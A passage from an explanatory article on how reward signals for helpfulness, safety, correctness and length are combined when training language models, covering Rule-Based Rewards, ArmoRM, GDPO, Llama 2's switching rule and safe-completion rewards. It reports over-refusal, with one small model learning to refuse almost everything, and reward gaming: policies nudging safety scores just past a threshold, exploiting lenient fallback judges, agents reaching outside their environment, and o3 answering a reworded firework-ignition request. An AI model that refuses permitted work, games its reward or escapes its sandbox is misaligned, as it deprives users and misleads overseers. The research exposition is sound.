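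| Training | Safe responses | Harmless requests answered | Safe responses to unsafe prompts from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Plus Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The first two columns come from members of the research team, who judged responses without knowing which model had written them. The last comes from Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier.

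OpenAI mainly compares the models by F1 score, which combines the first two columns and weights both kinds of error equally. Rule-Based Rewards scored 97.1 and the human-ratings baseline scored 91.7. But the model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so a model can beat the baseline on this measure without any safety training. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal might still choose the model trained on human ratings.

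That baseline also depended heavily on its data. Its first version refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, because only a third of the harmless requests in the safety data came with an example of a bad refusal. The researchers corrected this by adding more examples of bad refusals. With Rule-Based Rewards, the grader penalises each unnecessary refusal as it occurs during training, so the method does not depend on the right mix of examples. When the researchers added the rules to the cautious reward model, a medium-sized policy answered 91.7% of harmless requests, up from 75.3%.

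The same paper compares fitted weights with weights set by hand. The hand-set version gave an ideal response 1 point, an acceptable one with flawed style 1/3, a poor or illogical one −1/3, and one with disallowed content −1. A second version multiplied these scores by 10.

| Weights | Safe responses | Harmless requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
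| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

(Judging by the paper's discussion of the results, the first two column headings in its table appear to be swapped.) With the smaller hand-set weights, the policy learned to refuse but rarely learned the right style. The 2/3-point difference between an ideal refusal and a clumsy one was probably too small compared with the variation in the helpfulness score. Multiplying the weights by 10 mostly fixed this but produced more unnecessary refusals. Fitting the weights gave the fewest unnecessary refusals but reduced safety somewhat.

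OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used rule-based rewards. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has included them in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4. Later work has tried to avoid writing the rules by hand. *AutoRule* (2025), for example, extracts them from a language model's reasoning.

### Predicting weights for each prompt

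Safety should count for much more when someone asks about explosives than when someone asks about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a small network to choose the weights for each prompt, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Their reward model, ArmoRM, is one of the two that made instruction following worse in the checklist study.

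ArmoRM uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns from absolute ratings, such as 4 out of 5, which preserve information that a comparison loses. A pair rated 5 and 1 and a pair rated 3 and 2 would look identical as comparisons. A second network with three hidden layers then reads the Llama model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1:

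$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

The researchers trained this network on pairs of preferred and rejected responses while keeping the 19 ratings fixed. Because the weights $g_i$ depend only on the prompt, the policy can't shift them by changing its response.

Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so any non-negative weights would have rewarded long answers. The fix was to subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating before applying the weights, $r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$, with $\lambda_i$ chosen so that the result had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average tendency to favour long answers, though long answers to particular kinds of prompt may still score too highly.

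On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 89.3 for one with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gains over the ordinary model were on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and difficult conversations (from 65.1 to 76.8), and it did slightly worse on ordinary conversations. The ordinary model had neither the 19 ratings nor the extra data behind them, so the comparison does not show how much the changing weights contributed.

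### Giving less weight to noisy rules

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, isolated the effect of the weights. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses against ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the ratings. They compared several ways of combining its ten outputs. Equal weights gave 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks, and a small network like ArmoRM's gave 86.0%.

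ENCORE itself reached 88.5% with a formula that requires no training. The researchers had noticed that some rules produced ratings spread evenly over the scale, while the ratings for others clustered on one or two values. Entropy measures this evenness. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy in picking the response that people preferred was −0.93. ENCORE therefore reduces a rule's weight as its entropy $H_k$ rises:

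$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

On a five-point scale, a rule that receives all five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that receives one rating 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33, and gets about 1.9 times the weight of the first.

Li and colleagues suggest that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing. But a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and receives the highest weight, although it can't distinguish any two responses. Their theorem concerns accuracy rather than entropy, since it proves that training would give little weight to a rule that does not rate better responses higher. Part of the benefit may come simply from ENCORE giving less weight to evenly spread ratings, which usually have a large variance and would dominate a sum with equal weights.

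Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%. Li and colleagues tested only reward models, so they did not show that a policy trained with ENCORE's weights would be safer.

### Normalising each reward separately

Weights can't restore a difference that the calculation of advantages has already removed. In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, examined what GRPO does to a sum of rewards. Their work at NVIDIA produced a variant called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

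$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

The difference shows up in a group of two responses with two rewards of 0 or 1:

| Response 1 earns | Response 2 earns | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | One reward | 0, 1 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
| Neither reward | Both rewards | 0, 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −1.414, +1.414 |

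(Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. The version in the first section would give ±1 where this one gives ±0.707.)

GRPO gives a response that earns both rewards the same advantage as one that earns a single reward, because it divides a difference of 2, rather than 1, by a standard deviation that is also twice as large. Under GDPO, each reward adds its own 0.707 to the advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images, proves more generally that responses with the same total get the same advantage under GRPO, however they earned it. GDPO usually gives such responses different advantages, although some combinations still cancel out, as explained in the section on reward hacking that comes from the combination.

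Ichihara and colleagues had already normalised each reward separately. GDPO adds a second normalisation across all the prompts in a training batch, so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

Normalising each reward separately also makes rare outcomes count for more. In a group of 16, if half the responses earn a reward, each of them gets +0.97. If only one response earns it, that response gets +3.75, and if only one misses it, that response gets −3.75. This helps the policy learn from a rare correct answer, but it also heavily penalises a rare formatting error.

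Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must choose a function and supply its arguments. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the call was correct, and the other, 0 or 1, whether the output had the required format. They trained small Qwen models on 4,000 examples and averaged the results of five runs:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
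| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, but only slightly with the larger model. Amazon's team had improved its search agent by removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but here the same change stopped the model from learning the format at all. This is possibly because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide, so it outweighs the format reward when they aren't rescaled.

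In its coding experiment, NVIDIA first rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the share of tests passed and for keeping correct answers short. With these two rewards, the model passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests on four benchmarks when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. The researchers then added a reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell on every benchmark, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests, but so did the share of tests passed, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. When weights are equal, each new reward reduces the relative influence of the others, including the one that matters most. With all three rewards, GDPO no longer led to more tests passed than GRPO overall, but it led to fewer errors and fewer long answers.

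### Lowering the weight on length

In the most informative of its experiments, NVIDIA trained the same DeepSeek model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response within the limit earned another. Responses soon became shorter. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the share of responses over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% under GRPO and to 0.2% under GDPO. Accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 50.2% under GRPO and to 53.1% under GDPO.

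A developer who cares more about correct answers would naturally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this, and they also tried paying the length reward only for correct answers. The table gives AIME accuracy followed by the share of over-length responses:

| Length weight | GRPO, all short responses rewarded | GDPO, all short responses rewarded | GRPO, only correct ones rewarded | GDPO, only correct ones rewarded |
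|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. Even at 0.25, more than 95% of responses stayed within the limit. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because stopping early is much easier for a model to learn than solving competition problems.

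Another possible reason is the way GRPO normalises rewards. Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong and only one is too long. With a length weight of 1, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0. With a weight of 0.25, they are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same in both cases and the weight has no effect. The same happens when all four are correct. In GDPO the weight does not cancel, but with a length weight of 0.5, a single over-length response in a group of 16 still gets −1.88 for length, which outweighs the +0.97 for a correct answer when half the group is correct.

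Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. The policy could then no longer get it by stopping early with a wrong answer. At a weight of 1, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, while over-length responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The section on making one reward depend on another covers such rules in general.

Liu and colleagues report that the weight then works more predictably, but their results show this only under GRPO, where the share of over-length responses rises steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight falls. Under GDPO, the share jumps to 31.9% at the first reduction and then hardly changes, while accuracy shows no clear trend. The accuracy figures are also less precise than they look, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems. A gain of 4.6 points is between one and two problems, although the researchers averaged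 16 attempts at each.

### Results from other groups

Other researchers have adopted GDPO quickly, with mixed results. *SteerablePlex* (2026) uses it to train a speech model with six rewards, and ignores any reward that is the same for every response in a group. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares two training runs of a small Qwen model. The runs differed only in whether they normalised the rewards before or after combining them. Normalising first gave a peak accuracy of 73.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 69.4% for combining first, and accuracy declined less later in training.

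Hu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from GDPO in their coding experiments. Across four benchmarks, GRPO and GDPO differed by no more than 0.2 points in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With 7 billion parameters, GDPO scored 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%. Their own method did better than both at every size, scoring 51.5% with the largest model, but no other group has yet confirmed this. The method keeps GRPO's sum of rewards and changes only the divisor, replacing covariances with correlations. This preserves the developer's chosen balance between the rewards but changes how strongly each prompt affects training.

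*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, reports the most negative results for GDPO. None of the four variants it covers, including one with five rewards, beat a baseline in which secondary rewards depended on correctness. *What Broke & Why* attributes this to normalisation, which gave minor rewards as much influence as correctness. Some of the runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against GDPO, but NVIDIA's own coding results show a similar dilution when a third reward is added.

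### What a weight controls

In a plain sum, the weights determine how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. If brevity has a weight of 0.5 and correctness a weight of 1, one point of correctness makes up for two points of brevity. This ratio affects which of two answers scores higher only when the rewards rank them differently. If both answers are correct, any positive weight on brevity favours the shorter one, so even a small weight can produce very short answers.

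If the software normalises each reward first, the weight applies to standard deviations instead of points. This gives the developer more control over each reward's influence on training, but the number of points of one reward needed to offset a point of another now changes from one group of responses to the next. Neither method lets a developer choose a particular outcome, such as 5% of answers over the limit, because the outcome also depends on how easily the policy can earn each reward.

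A weight can't rule out a response either. In the bank robbery example from the first section, the workable plan scored 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and the thoughtful explanation scored 1 and 2. With equal weights, the explanation wins by 3 points to 0. The plan wins once helpfulness has more than 2.5 times the weight of harmlessness. A developer might well want a weight that high for a question about the bank's opening hours, where an unhelpful answer has no advantage. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards handle this by applying different rules to requests the model should refuse and those it should answer, so the training software must first classify each request.

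## Switching between reward models

A switching rule uses only one scorer for each response, whereas a weighted sum counts every scorer on every prompt. When the safety scorer is used, helpfulness therefore cannot make up for harm. Meta used such a rule in 2023 to train Llama 2-Chat. More recent recipes often switch by type of task, for example using an answer check for maths problems and a reward model for poems.

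### The Llama 2 rule

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because it thought a single model might struggle to do both well. Each returns a score between 0 and 1. Meta's researchers also tagged the prompts in their training data that might elicit an unsafe response. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, the combined reward is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

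The reward is the safety score if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

The software then applies the logit function, $\ln\big(R_c/(1-R_c)\big)$, to recover the unbounded score that the reward model had squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 differ by only 0.01, but their logits are 3.89 and 4.60. The software then standardises the results by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. The coefficient on that penalty was 0.01 for the two smaller models, so a divergence of 100 incurred a penalty equal to one standard deviation of reward.

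Here are five cases, with invented scores:

| Prompt | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 0.95 | 0.10 | Safety | +2.94 |
| Tagged | 0.60 | 0.90 | Safety | +0.41 |
| Untagged | 0.14 | 0.90 | Safety | −1.82 |
| Untagged | 0.16 | 0.90 | Helpfulness | +2.20 |
| Untagged | 0.16 | 0.10 | Helpfulness | −2.20 |

Meta used this reward with PPO in the later rounds of training. In the earlier rounds, it sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Meta's human evaluations compare finished models with competitors such as ChatGPT, so they don't show how much the switch contributed.

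### The jump at the threshold

Between the third and fourth rows of the table, the safety score rises by only 0.02, but the reward rises by about 4 points. To gain as much through helpfulness alone, a response's helpfulness score would have to rise from 0.14 to 0.90. Above the threshold, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward, so scores of 0.16 and 0.99 lead to the same reward. The rule therefore gives the policy a strong incentive to get the safety score just above the threshold, but no incentive to raise it further.

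Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that a safety classifier is also least reliable for responses just over its threshold. They study systems in which a classifier screens each response and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. As a response looks more dangerous, showing it becomes less valuable and blocking it becomes more valuable. A well-chosen threshold is where the two values are equal, so the system is least valuable for responses at the threshold. Training a model only to avoid the filter tends to produce responses near that threshold. Their argument is about filters on deployed models, but Llama 2's threshold creates the same incentive during training.

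The jump can also favor the less safe response. The harmless but useless answer in the last row of the table gets a reward of −2.20, which is lower than the −1.82 for the response that failed the safety check. A response below the threshold can get up to −1.73, the logit of 0.15, and any response that passes with a helpfulness score under 0.15 gets less. With a switch, developers don't have to choose a weight, but training still compares a safety score with a helpfulness score when two responses to the same prompt fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

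NVIDIA avoided this problem in a recent run that trained an agent to use tools. As *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* explains, the usual reward is the share of required criteria that the agent meets, less a term for forbidden content. If the agent makes a forbidden change to its environment or causes a side effect that nobody asked for, the software switches to a different formula:

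$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25$$

If $c$ is the share of criteria met, an agent that meets all of them but causes a side effect gets a reward of 0 instead of 1, and one that meets 60% and causes a side effect gets −0.10 instead of 0.60. Completing more of the task still raises the reward slightly, but a run with a violation never gets more than a clean run that met no criteria. An agent that tries to reach the system behind the environment or to inject instructions gets −0.25 regardless of how much it completed.

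### How often the threshold is wrong

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89% of the responses scoring below it are unsafe and 55% of unsafe responses score below it. Out of 1,000 unsafe responses, 550 would score below the threshold, along with about 68 safe responses, and 450 would score above it.

The 450 misses matter most on untagged prompts, where only the helpfulness model would score them. The risk is smaller because Meta trained the helpfulness model partly on safety comparisons. On Meta's safety test set, it picked the preferred response 62.8% of the time, and the dedicated safety model did so only 64.5% of the time. Where annotators had called one response significantly better, the figures were 89.9% and 94.3%. The helpfulness model would presumably catch many of the worst misses, though the rule doesn't guarantee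 it.

False alarms probably make up a larger share of the responses below the threshold on everyday prompts than the precision suggests. Meta told its safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, and about 44% of the responses in the resulting data were unsafe. Suppose only 1% of responses to untagged prompts are unsafe, and the safety model misjudges about 5% of safe responses, as these figures imply. Then only about one in ten responses below the threshold would be unsafe, and the rest would lose their helpfulness scores for no reason. The real error rate is probably lower, since a soup recipe is easier to recognise as safe than a careful answer about explosives. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms further, but would let more unsafe responses through.

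### What happens when nothing rewards usefulness

Llama 2's rule does not use the helpfulness score on tagged prompts. In the bank robbery example from the first section, switching to the safety score ranks the bare refusal first, just ahead of the thoughtful explanation. An equally weighted sum ranks the explanation first, by 3 points to 1.

Meta's safety model could make up for a little of this. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of its training data, and they improved its accuracy particularly when both responses were safe. But on Meta's helpfulness test set, it picked the preferred response only 56.2% of the time, not far above chance. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, covered in the next section, keeps helpfulness in the calculation.

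Ball and Haupt tested a more extreme case, in which no prompt has a helpfulness reward. They used Llama Guard 2 to estimate the probability $t$ that a response is unsafe, with a filter that blocks responses at 0.5 or above. The reward was the distance from that cutoff:

$$R = |t - 0.5|$$

A clear refusal and a good answer to a harmless question both have a $t$ near 0 and receive almost the full 0.5. A blatantly harmful response, with a $t$ near 1, receives the same because the filter can easily catch it. The reward is therefore higher for responses that are easy to classify, and does not directly favour safe or useful ones.

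The researchers trained four open models with GRPO on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving unsafe answers. The rest were 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then rated the filtered output, and a blocked response received the lowest helpfulness score. In a second set of runs, the researchers added the score of a Skywork reward model to the guard's reward.

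| Model | Helpfulness before training | Change with guard only | Change with guard and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 | −0.73 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 | +0.04 | −0.05 |

With the guard alone, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The larger models stayed helpful on average without any reward for it. All four models became less harmful. For example, the harmfulness rating of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.19 to 0.03.

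Ball and Haupt attribute the collapse to the smallest model's limited capacity, which fits another of their measurements. Before training, 99% of that model's responses to ordinary instructions had a $t$ below 0.1 or above 0.9, so refusing them could gain it very little. The model may have learned to refuse dangerous prompts but lacked the capacity to limit its refusals to them.

On harmful questions, which Llama 2's rule would tag, the larger models' helpfulness fell by 0.11 to 0.18 points. This loss doesn't show in their averages, and part of it may be harmful help that the models stopped giving. Helpfulness also depended on the choice of guard. When the researchers replaced Llama Guard 2 with ShieldGemma, which has 2 billion parameters, the helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 2.99 to 2.10. With a guard of only 125 million parameters, it fell from 3.02 to 2.71. Training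 lasted for only one pass through the prompts, with responses of at most 96 tokens, so a longer run might have made the larger models more likely to refuse.

The same paper tests a reward that switches according to the prompt, which a classifier labels as safe or unsafe. On safe prompts, the reward rises as the response looks safer, but on unsafe prompts it rises as the response looks more dangerous, because the filter should then block it more easily. Training with this reward gave worse results than no training. Helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 points in all four models, and harmfulness rose in three of them, from 0.14 to 0.27 in the largest. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit harmful text, and the filter did not catch all of it.

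### Routing by type of task

Safety and helpfulness scorers can both rate the same response, but many other scorers work only on certain tasks. Unit tests, for example, can score code but not a poem. Developers therefore route each prompt to a scorer that suits it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simple version, which uses rules for questions whose answers a program can check and a reward model for the rest.

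Alibaba's Qwen team went further in 2025. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, and three kinds of reward:

| Reward | How it works | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Code checks the response | Instruction following and format |
| Model with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares the response with a known answer | Tasks where a correct answer can take many forms |
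| Model without a reference answer | A reward model trained on human preferences gives a score | Open questions, where the aim is a helpful and engaging answer |

The Qwen team did not give weights for tasks that use more than one kind of reward.

The choice of scorer can matter even within one subject. For science and maths problems, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares a model that judges correctness with a standard program for checking maths answers. Over 450 training steps on an internal model, training with the judge gave results 2.0% better on average. Rule-based checks still score logic, code and instruction following. For open-ended requests, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and lowers the score if the response is too long.

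### How routing changes the balance between goals

Routing removes much of the scaling problem described in the previous section. GRPO compares responses only to others for the same prompt, so it never compares a maths verifier's score of 0 or 1 with a chat reward model's score of anywhere from −4 to 12. Dividing by each group's standard deviation also gives maths and chat responses advantages of similar size.

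Without that division, the scale of each reward matters again. A chat reward with a standard deviation of 2 would produce advantages four times as large as a maths reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. NVIDIA's recent runs on expert-built tasks leave the division out, and so does the formula for training agents in *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai's report on its model. Developers who do this need to keep their scorers on similar scales. For reasoning tasks, GLM-5's judges all return a binary result, which removes most of the difference in scale.

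With routing, the mix of prompts largely determines how much each reward model influences training, as weights do in a sum. If 90% of prompts are science questions, science dominates the updates even if every scorer has the same scale. GLM-5's developers kept maths, science, code and tool use roughly balanced, and saw gains in all four. In GLM-5's agent training, each task runs its own scoring code as a separate service, and a central program controls how many responses come from each task. A developer can therefore shift the balance between coding and search during a run without changing either reward.

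Prompt difficulty also changes the balance, since a problem that the policy always solves provides no training signal in GRPO. NVIDIA removes prompts that the model already answers correctly every time and orders the rest by difficulty.

### Training on every task at once

NVIDIA used to train its Nemotron models on different tasks in separate stages. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it now trains on all of them together. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, while scores improved steadily when the model trained on 21 environments at once, covering areas such as maths, code, safety, chat and instruction following. An environment is a set of prompts with its own scorer, and sometimes with tools for the model to use. This is evidence for mixing tasks within a run, but it doesn't show that one scorer per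 task is better than several.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same approach applied to more tasks, including office work and structured output. Each batch contains 8,192 responses, 16 for each prompt, so each update uses about 512 prompts.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA extends this approach by combining verifiable tasks and human-preference training in one stage and sending each response to the verifier or reward model for its environment. For example, a response to a competitive programming problem gets a reward of 1 if the program gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. Clear comments or a good explanation don't increase this reward, just as usefulness doesn't increase the reward on Llama 2's tagged prompts. The policy has to learn those habits from other tasks.

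NVIDIA's recipes address safety both in a separate environment and through the reward model that scores chat. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a generative reward model on human preferences and synthetic safety data. The model reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score. Therefore, even if the router treats a risky prompt as ordinary chat, a reward model with some safety training still scores the responses.

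To train the chat specialist for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA compares every response with one written by Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The score is the mean of the marks on the individual rubrics. This mean replaced an overall mark, although Gunjal and colleagues had found that an overall mark worked better in medicine. NVIDIA reports no comparison of the two methods.

### When one task needs several scorers

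Routing determines which scorers apply to a prompt. If more than one applies, developers still need a rule to combine their scores. GLM-5's general training aims for correctness, emotional intelligence and quality at the particular task. Z.ai calls correctness a prerequisite for the other two, because a polished answer with a false claim can mislead the user. But its report describes blending the scores rather than using correctness as a gate, and it doesn't give the weights.

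Z.ai combines rules, ordinary reward models and language-model judges so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. It says ordinary reward models give steadier scores than judges but are easier to exploit. Combining the three types also raises the same questions about scale as in the previous section.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines two rewards for a language model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average is multiplied by 5. Some of the data also comes with a program that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The judge and program are weighted 9:1. If the two scores are averaged with those weights, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, about as much as a 0.56-point drop in the judge's average rating. The program is meant to anchor the judge's score, which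 is easier to exploit, but at this weight a prediction can fail the check and still score well.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), a recipe for training agents on many kinds of task, includes a reward router that reads the data attached to each task and chooses a rule-based check, a rubric or both. The developers convert both types of score to 0 or 1, so they have the same range. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the response instead.

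This fallback keeps a good answer from scoring zero because of a software error. It also makes the choice of scorer depend on the response. If certain malformed outputs crash the check and the language model is more lenient, the policy could learn to produce them. With Llama 2's threshold, the policy can also change which scorer applies, by changing the safety score of its response. It cannot do so when a tag on the prompt selects the scorer, because the prompt is fixed before the policy writes anything.

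### Open weights and unpublished rewards

Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal the rewards used to train it. On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral previewed its Large 4 model, which has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company released the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training that improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores. Mistral's summary, published with the weights, covers performance, reasoning modes and self-hosting, but not the rewards. For an earlier reasoning model, the company had explained that rewards depended on correct formatting and encouraged the model to reason and answer in the user's language.

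Anthropic's 2022 papers describe its early methods in detail, including the single reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the use of AI judgements guided by written principles. Both papers predate the first public Claude model, so we can't infer from them how Anthropic combines scores today. In 2025, Google described the reward for Gemini 2.5 as a combination of a reward model trained on human preferences and a "critic", a prompted model that grades responses against rubrics. It named the scorers but didn't give their weights. Readers can calculate the reward that Llama 2's rule gives for any pair of scores, but they can't do the same for current Claude or Gemini models from these accounts.

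## Multiplying scores and making one reward depend on another

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for harm. With Llama 2's switch, helpfulness doesn't count on a tagged prompt, so a bare refusal can earn the highest reward. Multiplying the two scores avoids both problems, because an answer needs a good score on each to earn a high reward. Conditional rewards apply a similar idea to secondary goals such as brevity, which count only once the answer does well enough on the main goal.

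### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models, including o3, to decide from the prompt whether to answer or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. They used two differently worded prompts to ask o3 for the same information, namely the battery, current and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered in full when they worded the request as a technical calculation, but refused when they opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

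Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the answer instead. Two reward models read the prompt and the final response. One gives a safety score $s$, which is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline case. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

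$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. In the bank robbery example, offering to talk through the user's money trouble would count as a useful alternative. A refusal can therefore earn a good reward, but only if it helps the user in this way.

Besides changing the reward, OpenAI fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on examples of full answers, answers limited to general information, and refusals with alternatives. It also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy barred anything close to advice on wrongdoing, while under the new one the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, but it must still refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm.

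### What multiplication does to the trade-off

Suppose a user asks a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses. These scores are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| General advice and safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The safe alternatives come first under both rules. Under the product, the full answer would win only if its safety score exceeded 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Under the sum, a developer could put the full answer first by giving helpfulness more than 1.75 times the weight of safety. Weights don't change the order under the product, because doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward. To make safety count for more, a developer would have to raise the safety score to a power greater than 1. Squaring it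 would lower the full answer's reward to 0.08, just below that of the bare refusal.

Without the square, the partly unsafe answer scores well above the refusal. If the policy produces only those two kinds of answer, training will favour the partly unsafe one. The fine-tuning examples probably help, because they teach the policy to write safe alternatives before reinforcement learning begins.

The derivatives show how much a small improvement in either score is worth:

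$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s} = h, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial h} = s$$

When helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, raising safety from 0.2 to 1.0 adds 0.72 to the reward of an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9, but only 0.04 if the helpfulness is 0.05. In a sum, the gain would be the same in both cases. The incentive to become safer therefore vanishes as helpfulness approaches zero. A polite reply with no useful content earns almost nothing, hardly more than an equally useless insult.

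The incentive to become more helpful also disappears as the safety score approaches zero. The rule is meant to do this, since better bomb instructions should not earn a higher reward. But if every response in a GRPO group has a safety score of 0, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

### Testing safe completions

OpenAI ran a controlled experiment with two models trained with a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. One had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

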